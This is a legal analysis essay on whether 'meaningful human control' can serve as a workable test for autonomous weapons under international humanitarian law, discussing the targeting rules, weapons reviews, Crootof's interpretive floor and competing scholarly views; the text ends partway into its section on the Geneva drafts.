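# Is "Meaningful Human Control" a Workable Legal Test for Autonomous Weapons?

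## The phrase, the targeting rules and weapons reviews

"Meaningful human control" is a proposed legal requirement that people keep substantive, not just formal, control over weapons or the attacks they carry out with them. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Many governments have since endorsed it in some form without agreeing on what it requires. Legal scholars disagree about whether it could serve as a legal rule. Some think it would fill a gap in international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars may be fought. Others think that existing law is already sufficient, or that the phrase is too vague to apply.

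### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets (apply force to them) without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is widely used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives nearly the same definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, as do Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

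After a person switches on such a weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. The system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when the two match. That person therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A more typical example is a close-in weapon system such as the Phalanx gun, which many warships carry and which can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down faster than a sailor could react. The Israeli Harpy is more contentious. This loitering munition circles over an area looking for enemy radars and attacks those it finds, without a human approving the particular target.

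Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, points out that some campaigners instead define autonomous weapons as those that operate "without" meaningful human control. Under that definition, a duty of control automatically bans every autonomous weapon. The functional definition leaves open whether it does.

### The three targeting rules

Most of the written law on choosing targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Much the same rules bind states that have not joined the treaty as customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding.

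In a simple example, an enemy unit has requisitioned three utility trucks from a local firm to carry soldiers to the front. A commander learns that the trucks have stopped on a village's main street with the soldiers aboard, and considers an air strike.

The first rule is distinction. Under Article 48 the commander may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The soldiers are combatants. The trucks are civilian property, but Article 52 makes an object a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. These trucks qualify while they carry troops. Once the unit hands them back, they become civilian objects again, even though they look the same.

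The proportionality rule in Article 51 bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to estimate how many villagers the strike would kill or injure and how it would affect their homes, then weigh that against the value of stopping three truckloads of soldiers. The treaty gives no formula for comparing the two. The commander's decision is judged by what he or she could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack that turns out badly is not unlawful for that reason alone.

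Article 57 adds precautions. The commander must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the trucks are carrying soldiers. The precautions also cover the choice of weapon and timing, so the commander might use a smaller bomb or wait until the trucks reach open road. If the attack may affect civilians, the commander must warn them unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the passengers are fleeing families, the commander must call off the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

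Suppose the commander instead releases a loitering munition with orders to hit any truck of that shape on the road during the next two hours. The same three rules apply, but the commander has to make the judgements before knowing which truck will trigger the strike. In the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the system might make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. The ICRC warns of almost this case, in which a weapon set to detect repurposed utility trucks may well find similar ones full of refugees. States seem to agree that commanders may rely on autonomous functions for some of this work, within limits, but Bruun and colleagues found no agreement on where those limits lie.

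### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

The targeting rules govern particular attacks, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether the weapon's use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Buchan (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this duty, known as weapons review, is one of the few in humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

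The words "some or all" matter because, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), a weapon may pass for one use and fail for another. The reviewer therefore has to look at the expected use as well as the design. A bomb with a very wide blast may be acceptable in a desert but almost impossible to use lawfully in a town. The reviewer can approve such a weapon with conditions, which go into the rules of engagement. However, the state need consider only normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

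Among other things, the reviewer checks the weapon against two older general bans, which condemn weapons as such and not just particular attacks:

- Article 51(4) covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
- Article 35(2) covers weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It protects soldiers as well as civilians.

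The first ban covers only weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A rifle that soldiers can aim accurately does not fall under it, even though firing that rifle into a crowd would be an unlawful attack.

Neither ban is precise. Crootof compares their imprecision with that of meaningful human control, and uses landmines to show how much room for disagreement they leave. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not. The general ban could not settle that argument, and most states dealt with anti-personnel mines in a separate 1997 treaty that prohibits them outright. A vague ban can evidently survive as law, but it may not settle the case that people most want settled.

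### Where the phrase came from

Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded the campaign group Article 36 in Britain in 2011 and named it after the treaty provision, according to *Article 36*, an entry in the Union of International Associations' directory. In April 2013 the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, and the same day announced a paper on British policy in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

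That paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), started from an apparent contradiction. A minister had told the House of Lords a month earlier that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as "entirely legal" if the controlling system could assess the legal principles properly. Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that somebody had set the parameters of the mission. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets those parameters, and that this is not enough.

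The group used the word "meaningful" to rule out this reading. It asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group thought there was a strong argument that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with humanitarian law, but it conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require this kind of control, and it wanted a treaty that would.

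Crootof traces the phrase's influence to the group's later briefing paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. By then the phrase was already spreading, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that the phrase appealed to diplomats and the public because they could use it without technical knowledge. It also expressed an aim that states might share without having to predict the technology, and it left room for ethical worries as well as legal ones. According to Crootof, it also helped that people found it hard to say exactly what was troubling about autonomous weapons when armed forces already had so many automatic ones.

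The vagueness was partly intentional. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept still needs collective definition. Moyes had co-founded the group that coined the phrase. On this account, the phrase was meant to start a negotiation, so it is not surprising that lawyers who treat it as a finished test find it inadequate.

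### In, on and off the loop

Military writers often describe human control by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Crootof uses these terms to describe three imaginary states that all support meaningful human control. State X requires an informed human to approve each action the weapon might take, so the human is "in the loop". State Y requires only that a human operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions, so the human is "on the loop". State Z considers the original programming sufficient control, so the human can be "off the loop" afterwards.

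A ship's anti-missile gun may run in automatic mode while a sailor supervises it and can switch it off. State X would have to call this unlawful, because nobody approves each shot. States Y and Z would both allow it. If there were no sailor, State Y would object as well. All three could sign a treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it, and each could honestly believe that it was complying.

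These positions are realistic. Supporters of a ban tend to favour State X's reading, which Crootof notes would permit essentially only semi-autonomous weapons. She illustrates State Z's position with an observer's report that an American delegate implied in 2014 that humans control autonomous weapons because they program them.

A weakness of the loop vocabulary is that it describes the human's position but not what the human understands. Someone who presses a button every time a red light comes on is in the loop, but Crootof calls such a person "merely a human rubber stamp". UNIDIR saw the campaigners' phrase as an improvement because it draws attention to the quality of control. A supervisor who knows the system well and has time to stop it may exercise more control than an operator who approves every strike without understanding any of them.

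### What makes a legal test workable

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed legal result to particular facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which anyone who drives faster has broken. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires somebody to judge the traffic and the weather. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever applies a standard gives it content afterwards.

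Weapons law contains both precise rules and open standards. To fall outside the treaty ban on cluster munitions, a weapon that scatters smaller explosives must, among other things, hold fewer than ten of them. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", which has no numerical threshold. Proportionality is still one of the central rules of humanitarian law, so the similar openness of "meaningful" does not by itself make "meaningful human control" unworkable as a legal test.

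Proportionality has other features that make it usable, though, and a test of human control would need them too. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) measures how far international arrangements resemble law by their obligation (whether states are bound), precision (whether the text defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority under it). For a test that commanders and weapons reviewers have to use, those dimensions translate into four practical criteria.

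1. There must be a known addressee, someone who has the duty. Article 57 places several of its precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With human control, the duty might fall on the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the one who orders the strike or the operator who carries it out.
2. There must be a known object, the thing that the duty covers. For proportionality it is the attack. Human control might cover the whole weapon, its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. Even "each attack" is uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that strikes five times has made one attack or five.
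3. There must be a way to tell breach from compliance. Proportionality is hard to judge, but people know which two things to compare. States X, Y and Z do not agree on what to look for.
4. Someone must be in a position to apply the test. That could be a commander with a legal adviser, a weapons reviewer or a court.

The third and fourth criteria are connected. A court judges an attack afterwards and can work out what a standard requires case by case, as Kaplow describes. But a weapons reviewer has to decide before anyone has used the weapon, and needs to know by then what "meaningful" requires.

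## Crootof's argument that existing law should limit what human control may demand

Crootof's 2016 article accepts that "meaningful human control" is imprecise and argues that this is partly an advantage. She does not tell the weapons reviewer what "meaningful" requires, but she sets one limit, which she calls an interpretive floor. Under it, nobody should read a requirement of human control in a way that conflicts with distinction, proportionality or precautions, or that weakens the protection these rules give.

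### Four attempts to define control

By the time Crootof wrote, several organisations had listed what meaningful control would involve. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning group of academics separate from the ICRC, published three "minimum necessary" conditions in May 2014. These conditions describe what a commander with nearly complete control would know and do.

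In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started instead from weapons that armed forces already use and looked for what human control over them has in common. One case is a fighter pilot with seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, who knows only what sensors and computers report. Another is the defensive systems that at least 30 countries have for shooting down incoming missiles, rockets or planes. They judged that people control all these weapons in some meaningful sense, and drew three components of meaningful human control from the cases.

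Two more lists came out of a meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. Article 36 (2016) expanded its three requirements of 2013 into four "key elements", including accountability. The Red Cross gave its list in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2016), a statement to the same meeting.

| | What people must know | What people must do | Stopping the weapon | The weapon and its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
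| ICRAC | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | Take an active mental part, with time to deliberate | A means of rapid suspension or abortion | No condition |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Make informed, conscious decisions | No condition | Proper design and testing, trained operators |
| Article 36 | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the context | Judge and act in good time | A potential for timely intervention | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
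| ICRC | No separate condition | Oversee the weapon's operation | The ability to deactivate it if need be | Predictability, reliability and strict limits on task, target, place and time |

Crootof writes that for the ICRC meaningful human control "entails" the operational constraints in the last row. In the statement itself, the ICRC said more cautiously that people's ability to control existing weapons "seems to be closely linked to" those constraints, and it did not offer them as a definition. It later told another expert meeting, more firmly, that compliance with the law would require a minimum level of human control, and it listed much the same elements.

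Crootof thinks that such lists move the debate in a productive direction but do not make the standard precise. With the CNAS components, for example, states that used to argue about "meaningful" would instead argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" or "proper training". Similarly, when the ICRC recommended new binding rules in 2021, an analyst told Defense One (2021) to expect the debate to turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

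Her criticism of "sufficient information" is a little unfair, because Horowitz and Scharre say the information must be sufficient to judge whether the attack is lawful. That ties the word to the targeting rules, which is close to what Crootof wants. A more serious weakness of their method is that it assumes present practice is satisfactory. They build their definition from that practice, so it is hard to use the definition to criticise it. They write that defensive systems have existed for decades without raising significant legal questions. Yet they also mention that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the pilots.

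None of the lists specifies whether people must control the whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Even within a single attack, people could control why someone is a target, how the force is applied, who is harmed, or when and where it happens. The lists also leave open which level of command must exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has written the rules of engagement, a local commander has approved the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the room is a civilian. The commanders and the soldiers all exercise some control. Crootof asks whether the standard should be different for cyber operations, where waiting for a person to approve each action would be a "dangerous impediment".

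Several states dismissed meaningful human control as "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report on a 2015 meeting, which Crootof quotes.

### The case for leaving it vague

Crootof replies that vagueness may be the concept's strength. International law depends on states' consent, and states often find it easier to agree on a vague but progressive principle and work out its content later. Her example is the right to life in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which all states can support even if they disagree about abortion and capital punishment.

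Crootof also thinks open terms suit new technology, because they rule out the extremes immediately and leave room to adapt. The two general weapons bans already work this way. They allow good-faith disagreement about the cases in between, such as the American defence of "smart" landmines. She suggests a third general ban, on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. States would apply it in their weapons reviews, and their practice would gradually make "meaningful human control" more concrete.

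The landmine example can also weaken Crootof's argument, because most states had to turn to a treaty specific to landmines. Human Rights Watch (2016) treats such treaties as the model. It points out that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control.

Ten years of diplomacy have partly tested her prediction, and the phrase did attract support. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Filling the Empty Box* that it met with immediate interest, unlike the calls for a ban. *Command Responsibility* (2021), which cites Crootof, likewise grants that an ambiguous term can help win diplomatic consensus.

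But the early agreement she hoped for has not included the United States. Several delegations to the Group of Governmental Experts, which negotiates on these weapons in Geneva, have pressed for "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, American representatives opposed both wordings in March 2025 and again in March 2026. They said that existing law does not require such standards and that the standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Opinion within the American armed forces varies, however. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a serving Army lawyer, argues for meaningful human control.

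The concept has also been slow to gain definite content. Heather Roff, who developed it with Moyes, looked back on its first decade in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She had "not seen much clarity on any issues result", and she described the standards for meaningful control as sliding goalposts. Interpretations still vary widely. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that even a weapon with no human in or on the loop can be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will, a position close to that of Crootof's imaginary State Z.

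An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague to be of practical use and proposes "mindful" instead. Ten years earlier, the group Article 36 had written that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all be just as vague until states agreed on what the control consists of. That seems right, but it also means that the phrase can have little legal effect until they agree.

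### How the interpretive floor works

Human control usually makes it easier to follow the targeting rules. Crootof gives the example of precautions, where an operator with more control over a weapon can do more to spare civilians. But Crootof worries about cases where control and the rules conflict, and somebody might sacrifice existing protections to get more control.

Crootof applies this argument to ICRAC's definition and raises three objections, the first two taken from Horowitz and Scharre. The first is that armies have fought without a perfect live view of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", so a duty of "full" awareness would outlaw many ordinary weapons. The second is that a duty to be able to abort every attack would outlaw most projectiles, since even a thrown rock can't be called back. The third is that defensive systems may engage an incoming missile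 before any human knows it exists. If the law required "active cognitive participation", the missile might kill the crew before they could participate.

ICRAC's conditions are closer to existing law than this suggests. Article 57 already obliges commanders to call off some attacks, and ICRAC goes further by demanding that they always have the means to do so. Horowitz and Scharre think that much of the trouble with the awareness condition comes from the word "full", and they prefer the "adequate" information that the NGO Article 36 had asked for in 2013. ICRAC's members have since developed their position. In the ICRAC working paper *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) discuss training and design, which the 2014 conditions left out.

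The catapult and rock examples show that ICRAC's definition is stricter than existing law, but not that it undermines that law, because a rule can forbid a lawful weapon without making anyone less safe. To show that the definition undermines existing law, Crootof needs a case in which requiring more human control would lead to more harm.

Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition, which steers itself to a target that a human has chosen, or a piloted bomber. In many cases, she argues, the munition is far better for both sides. It keeps the attacker's forces at a distance, and because it is accurate, the commander needs less explosive force to be sure of destroying the target, so fewer civilians are likely to die. A rule that favoured the bomber because it had a human aboard would give up these advantages for the sake of control.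 She then extends the argument to autonomous weapons, which "promise a next-generation combination of distance, accuracy, and lethality".

The example has a gap, and this objection is original to this report. A bomber's crew can turn back before releasing its bombs, but nobody can recall them afterwards. If ICRAC's third condition forbids every projectile that people cannot stop in flight, it forbids the bombs as well as the munition. If it requires only that the commander can cancel before launch, both satisfy it. The condition favours the bomber only if the law counts the munition's flight as part of the attack but not the fall of the bombs.

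Roff agrees with Crootof about precision munitions. In her CERL essay she calls it "at best wrong-headed and at worst inhumane" to insist on an unguided bomb because a human releases it. She adds that meaningful human control always meant the rules and processes by which people manage the use of force, not physical control of that kind. But she thinks extending the argument to autonomous weapons is a category mistake. Accuracy is a property of the munition, whereas autonomy describes how the whole system behaves, and an autonomous system could also include an unguided bomb. Evidence that guided bombs spare civilians therefore does not show that autonomous weapons will.

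### A floor that works as a ceiling

For civilians, Crootof's proposal is a floor, since no theory of human control may leave them with less protection than they already have. For the control requirement itself it works more like a ceiling. All her examples are of definitions that demand too much. The proposal does nothing extra about definitions that demand too little, such as State Z's view that programming is control enough, as long as each attack complies with the targeting rules. Those rules would apply to State Z anyway. (This objection, too, is original and does not come from a published reply.)

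Article 36's 2016 paper explains why the lenient side matters, although it was not a response to Crootof, who cites it. Commanders apply the targeting rules to each "attack", and the law does not fix how large an attack can be. The group feared that autonomous weapons would encourage people to stretch the concept of an attack to cover a wide area and a long time. A commander could then approve a large operation based on its broad expected results, even though it contained individual strikes that would be unlawful if judged separately. The group wanted to require human control partly to prevent this.

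If Article 36 is right, a looser reading of "attack" can lower the minimum that Crootof finds in existing law. She could reply that such a reading already violates the existing rules, properly understood. But then somebody has to say what the proper understanding is, and the campaigners answer that a requirement of human control would do that. Their concern has become more pressing since 2016. In its recent position paper, the ICRC reports a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and warns that this could erode the limits in humanitarian law.

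### Whose safety counts

Crootof concludes that lawyers must reject any definition that puts human control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians". The three targeting rules support the part of this conclusion about civilians but give little support to the part about soldiers.

Distinction also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, but none of the three rules protects the attacker's own troops. Their safety can still limit what the attacker owes to civilians, because a precaution that would expose the troops to great danger may not be "feasible".

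Crootof's floor therefore contains more than the law she bases it on. This objection is also original, though the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* touches on the point in discussing the duty of armed forces to protect their own people. It calls this duty a "secondary argument" for autonomous weapons that also applies to other weapons.

The difference matters when the interests of soldiers and civilians conflict. Suppose a control rule required a supervisor to stay close enough to watch the target area. Civilians might be safer, but the supervisor would be in more danger. If "soldiers and civilians" means that a rule must endanger both groups to fail Crootof's test, this rule passes. If added risk to soldiers is enough, the rule fails, and any military could defeat a control requirement by showing that it endangered its troops. Her discussion of defensive systems suggests the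 second reading because it mentions only the danger to troops, but the first reading fits the targeting rules much better.

### Whether autonomous weapons will reduce harm

Crootof's claims about autonomous weapons are more tentative than her claims about guided munitions. She writes that autonomous weapons "promise" accuracy and "may" decrease risk, and that strict definitions would sacrifice "potential" gains. She is forecasting these benefits, and the article gives no figures comparing civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with deaths from the alternatives. Her forecast was reasonable in 2016, but it was a weak basis for rejecting a legal definition outright.

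Recent strikes show that a guided weapon can hit its aim point exactly and still kill the wrong people if somebody has chosen the wrong target. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls three attacks: a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, and an apparent American strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026 that killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. The victims in 2021 included an aid worker who had been loading water jugs into his car. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* identifies the weapon used at the school as a Tomahawk, a guided cruise missile.

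These cases support Crootof's view that having humans in charge does not by itself protect anyone, but they do not show that autonomous weapons would do worse. She blames the Pentagon for the mistakes, and much of her later work, listed in the University of Richmond School of Law's *Rebecca Crootof*, concerns accountability and compensation for wartime harm, including her "war torts" proposal. However, the strikes weaken the link between accuracy and safety that her munition example depends on. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* is similarly sceptical about AI systems that help people choose targets, and warns against treating AI as the default solution to problems that remain deeply contested.

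Crootof's principle that existing law should limit what human control may demand could hold even if the forecast of fewer civilian deaths proved wrong. If autonomous weapons killed more civilians than the weapons they replaced, strict human control would no longer conflict with the targeting rules, and Crootof's test would give no reason to reject it to protect civilians.

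## Does human control add a duty to existing humanitarian law?

Crootof's floor applies when human control conflicts with the targeting rules. Whether control adds anything to those rules is a separate question. One way to answer it is to imagine an attack that satisfies distinction, proportionality and precautions without meaningful human control.

Suppose the commander in the truck example sends the loitering munition to search a supply road for two hours. After ninety minutes, it finds a matching truck full of enemy soldiers on an empty stretch and destroys it without hurting any civilians. Nobody had picked out that truck or was watching, and nobody could have called the munition back.

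The good result does not prove that the attack was lawful, because Article 57 governs the care that people take. A commander who knew nothing about the road and was lucky has still failed to verify the target. The test case must therefore also assume that the commander had good intelligence that only military traffic would use the road that evening, and took every other feasible precaution. Is anything about the attack still unlawful?

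### The argument that nothing is unlawful

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that human control adds no duty to existing humanitarian law. They wrote that a machine's selection of a target "does not violate the law of armed conflict" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). None of the three targeting rules specifies who or what must make the final selection. Anderson and Waxman added that autonomous weapons might eventually be more discriminating than people for some kinds of attack.

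On this view, a separate test could also do harm. The record of the 2015 Geneva meeting includes the objection that a new legal criterion would make targeting law ambiguous. A commander who now asks whether the expected harm is excessive would also have to ask whether the control is meaningful, and might not know what to do if the answers conflicted.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and argues that human control may be unnecessary or even detrimental. She starts from the duty of constant care, the general obligation that opens Article 57. The treaty does not define this duty, and Hua considers whether meaningful human control could help define it. She concludes that it is far from clear that the law requires any minimum level of control. Because the duty's purpose is to spare civilians, she judges human involvement by whether it helps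 to do that.

With simple weapons that follow "if-then" rules, she accepts that it may help, because a supervisor can see when the system is going wrong. Weapons based on machine learning get their behaviour from data and experience, and a supervisor may be unable to follow their reasoning or keep up with their speed. Approval then adds little, and an override could make things worse. Hua imagines a weapon that chooses target X, at a cost of ten civilian casualties, and a supervisor who switches to target Y because it looks more obviously lawful. If Y costs more lives, she argues, constant care would have required keeping the supervisor out. (Her article gives Y fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right, but this is evidently a slip.)

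Hua would replace the control test with a predictability test. She adopts Alan Schuller's standard, under which people may use a weapon without approving or supervising its attacks if they can reasonably predict that it will comply with humanitarian law. She adds a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible. She also wants developers to test each weapon with different operators, because some will trust the machine too much and others will override it when it is right.

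Her example shows that a rigid right of override could lead to deaths, but not that such a weapon is possible. She relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and found moves that human players had overlooked. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so the program could test its moves over and over. A targeting system has no comparable score to learn from, since people disagree about how much civilian harm is "excessive".

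Her position also has some tension. She values the weapon partly because it would choose targets that people would not have considered, yet she would allow it only if people could predict that its choices would be lawful. Extensive testing might resolve this by showing a low error rate, even if nobody could explain a particular choice. But people would still have to design the weapon, test it and decide where it is predictable enough to use, which Crootof's imaginary State Z would call meaningful human control.

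### The argument that the rules already require human judgement

Bruun and colleagues at SIPRI and the ICRC's position papers instead treat human control as part of obeying the existing targeting rules. On this view, the rules bind states and people, and a weapon cannot owe anyone a duty. What counts as excessive or feasible under the rules also depends on the circumstances, so people must keep enough control to evaluate that themselves. A commander who gives up that control has therefore already broken the existing rules.

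The duty of constant care supports both this view and Hua's. Hua quotes David Akerson, who argues that a force that replaces human input with autonomy still owes the duty but can no longer perform it. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that the conditions that justified launching a loitering munition may change quickly while it circles. In the test case, the enemy might hand the trucks back to their civilian owners half an hour after the launch. The duty to call off the attack would then be useless, because nobody could notice the change. The commander should have kept some way of noticing it or set a shorter time limit.

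This seems the best reading of the existing rules, but it does not set a fixed amount of control. People owe the duties, but that does not determine when they must exercise their judgement. A ship's crew may be able to exercise most of theirs when they switch on an anti-missile gun in an empty sea. Eric Talbot Jensen, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, denies that humanitarian law requires direct human control at all.

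The attack in the test case was therefore lawful if the intelligence justified a two-hour search. If it justified only twenty minutes, the commander failed to take feasible precautions, and a lawyer can reach that conclusion without invoking meaningful human control.

### The argument that control is a further duty

Others think that something is wrong even if the commander took every precaution. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three functions:

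- as a fail-safe, to stop a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people or excessive civilian harm;
- as a "catalyst for accountability", so that somebody is legally responsible if the weapon breaks the law;
- as a moral agent, so that a person and not a machine takes decisions affecting people's lives, including those of combatants.

In the test case the weapon worked properly and nobody committed a crime, so a fail-safe and an accountable person would have changed nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that safeguards should be in place anyway, just as a driver must wear a seat belt even on a journey without accidents. But the attack itself violates only the requirement for a moral agent, because a machine decided that the soldiers in that truck would die.

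To put these functions into practice, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of human control. At the first, a human selects and attacks the target. At the second, a human chooses from targets a program suggests. At the third, the program chooses the target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a human vetoes its choice, and at the fifth, it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. They would require one of the first two levels by default and let states agree on exceptions. Approval might be enough for targets that people had chosen during planning, and a veto might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. The munition in the test case operates at the fifth level, so the default would forbid it. However, they propose these rules for a legal instrument, such as a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional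 Weapons, and states have not adopted one.

For the accountability function, they cite Thompson Chengeta's article on what he calls the "emerging notion" of meaningful human control. The disarmament treaties that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cited in 2016 are good precedents for a new treaty but weaker evidence that a general duty already exists, because states that had such a duty would have had less need to ban particular weapons.

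Shany and Shereshevsky address the test case most directly, because they accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might obey humanitarian law better than people do. They still object, because the law permits soldiers to attack combatants but never obliges them to. They recall George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, in which he declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful. An autonomous weapon cannot reconsider an attack in this way, and might use all the force the law allows against every lawful target it finds. The soldiers in the truck lose the hope that somebody will spare them. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that losing the human choice to spare an enemy offends human dignity, whatever the number of casualties.

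The argument is hard to reconcile with the lawful use of older weapons. An artillery crew shelling a road from ten miles away cannot see the people it may hit or recall a shell, yet artillery is lawful. A commander can also choose not to launch the munition. Shany and Shereshevsky exclude this choice by defining control as the ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. They admit that the argument might not hold if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if engineers could program restraint into the weapons.

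They concede that it is difficult to call such weapons unlawful under existing humanitarian law, and look for support in more general principles. One is the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent. In 2009 the ICRC similarly used the principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against some lawful targets, but key states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that broad principles can also be used to weaken humanitarian protection, since a government could cite military necessity to justify withholding consent to relief operations.

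Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, linked the right to life with dignity and personal autonomy. It advised states not to develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they had established that the use would respect that right. In combat, humanitarian law normally prevails over human rights law because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that humanitarian law does not address the dignity problem, so human rights law can fill the gap. But they acknowledge that lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting during hostilities, and that the Committee raised questions without settling them. They ultimately prefer new rules written for these weapons.

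### Whether control is already customary law

New rules would be unnecessary if human control were already part of customary law. That would require a general practice among states that they believe is legally binding.

Military practice is mixed. Armed forces usually keep people involved in attacks, but they have military reasons to do so whatever the law requires. Many operate defensive systems that can fire automatically, and some have loitering munitions that choose among targets without human approval.

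Evidence that states believe in a separate duty is weaker still. In 2019 the Geneva expert group agreed by consensus that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law, and that its quality and extent should depend on the context. Shany and Shereshevsky see some state support for a control requirement in these principles, but call them ambiguous and non-binding. The United States rejects such a duty. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate similarly said that the references to control and human judgement in the expert group's final report "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law).

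Roughly 100 states now want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but asking for a new rule is not the same as believing that it already exists. The International Court of Justice faced a comparable split in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had passed many resolutions against their use, but so many states had voted against them or abstained that the Court could not find a shared belief that the use was already illegal. The case for human control as a separate customary duty looks no stronger. States must still exercise whatever human judgement the customary targeting rules require.

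### What the Geneva drafts would add

The expert group has spent three years on wording that could create such a duty. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the kind of instrument. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft prohibited using these weapons without human control and judgement. Article 36 (2025) called the link between human control and legal compliance central to the text.

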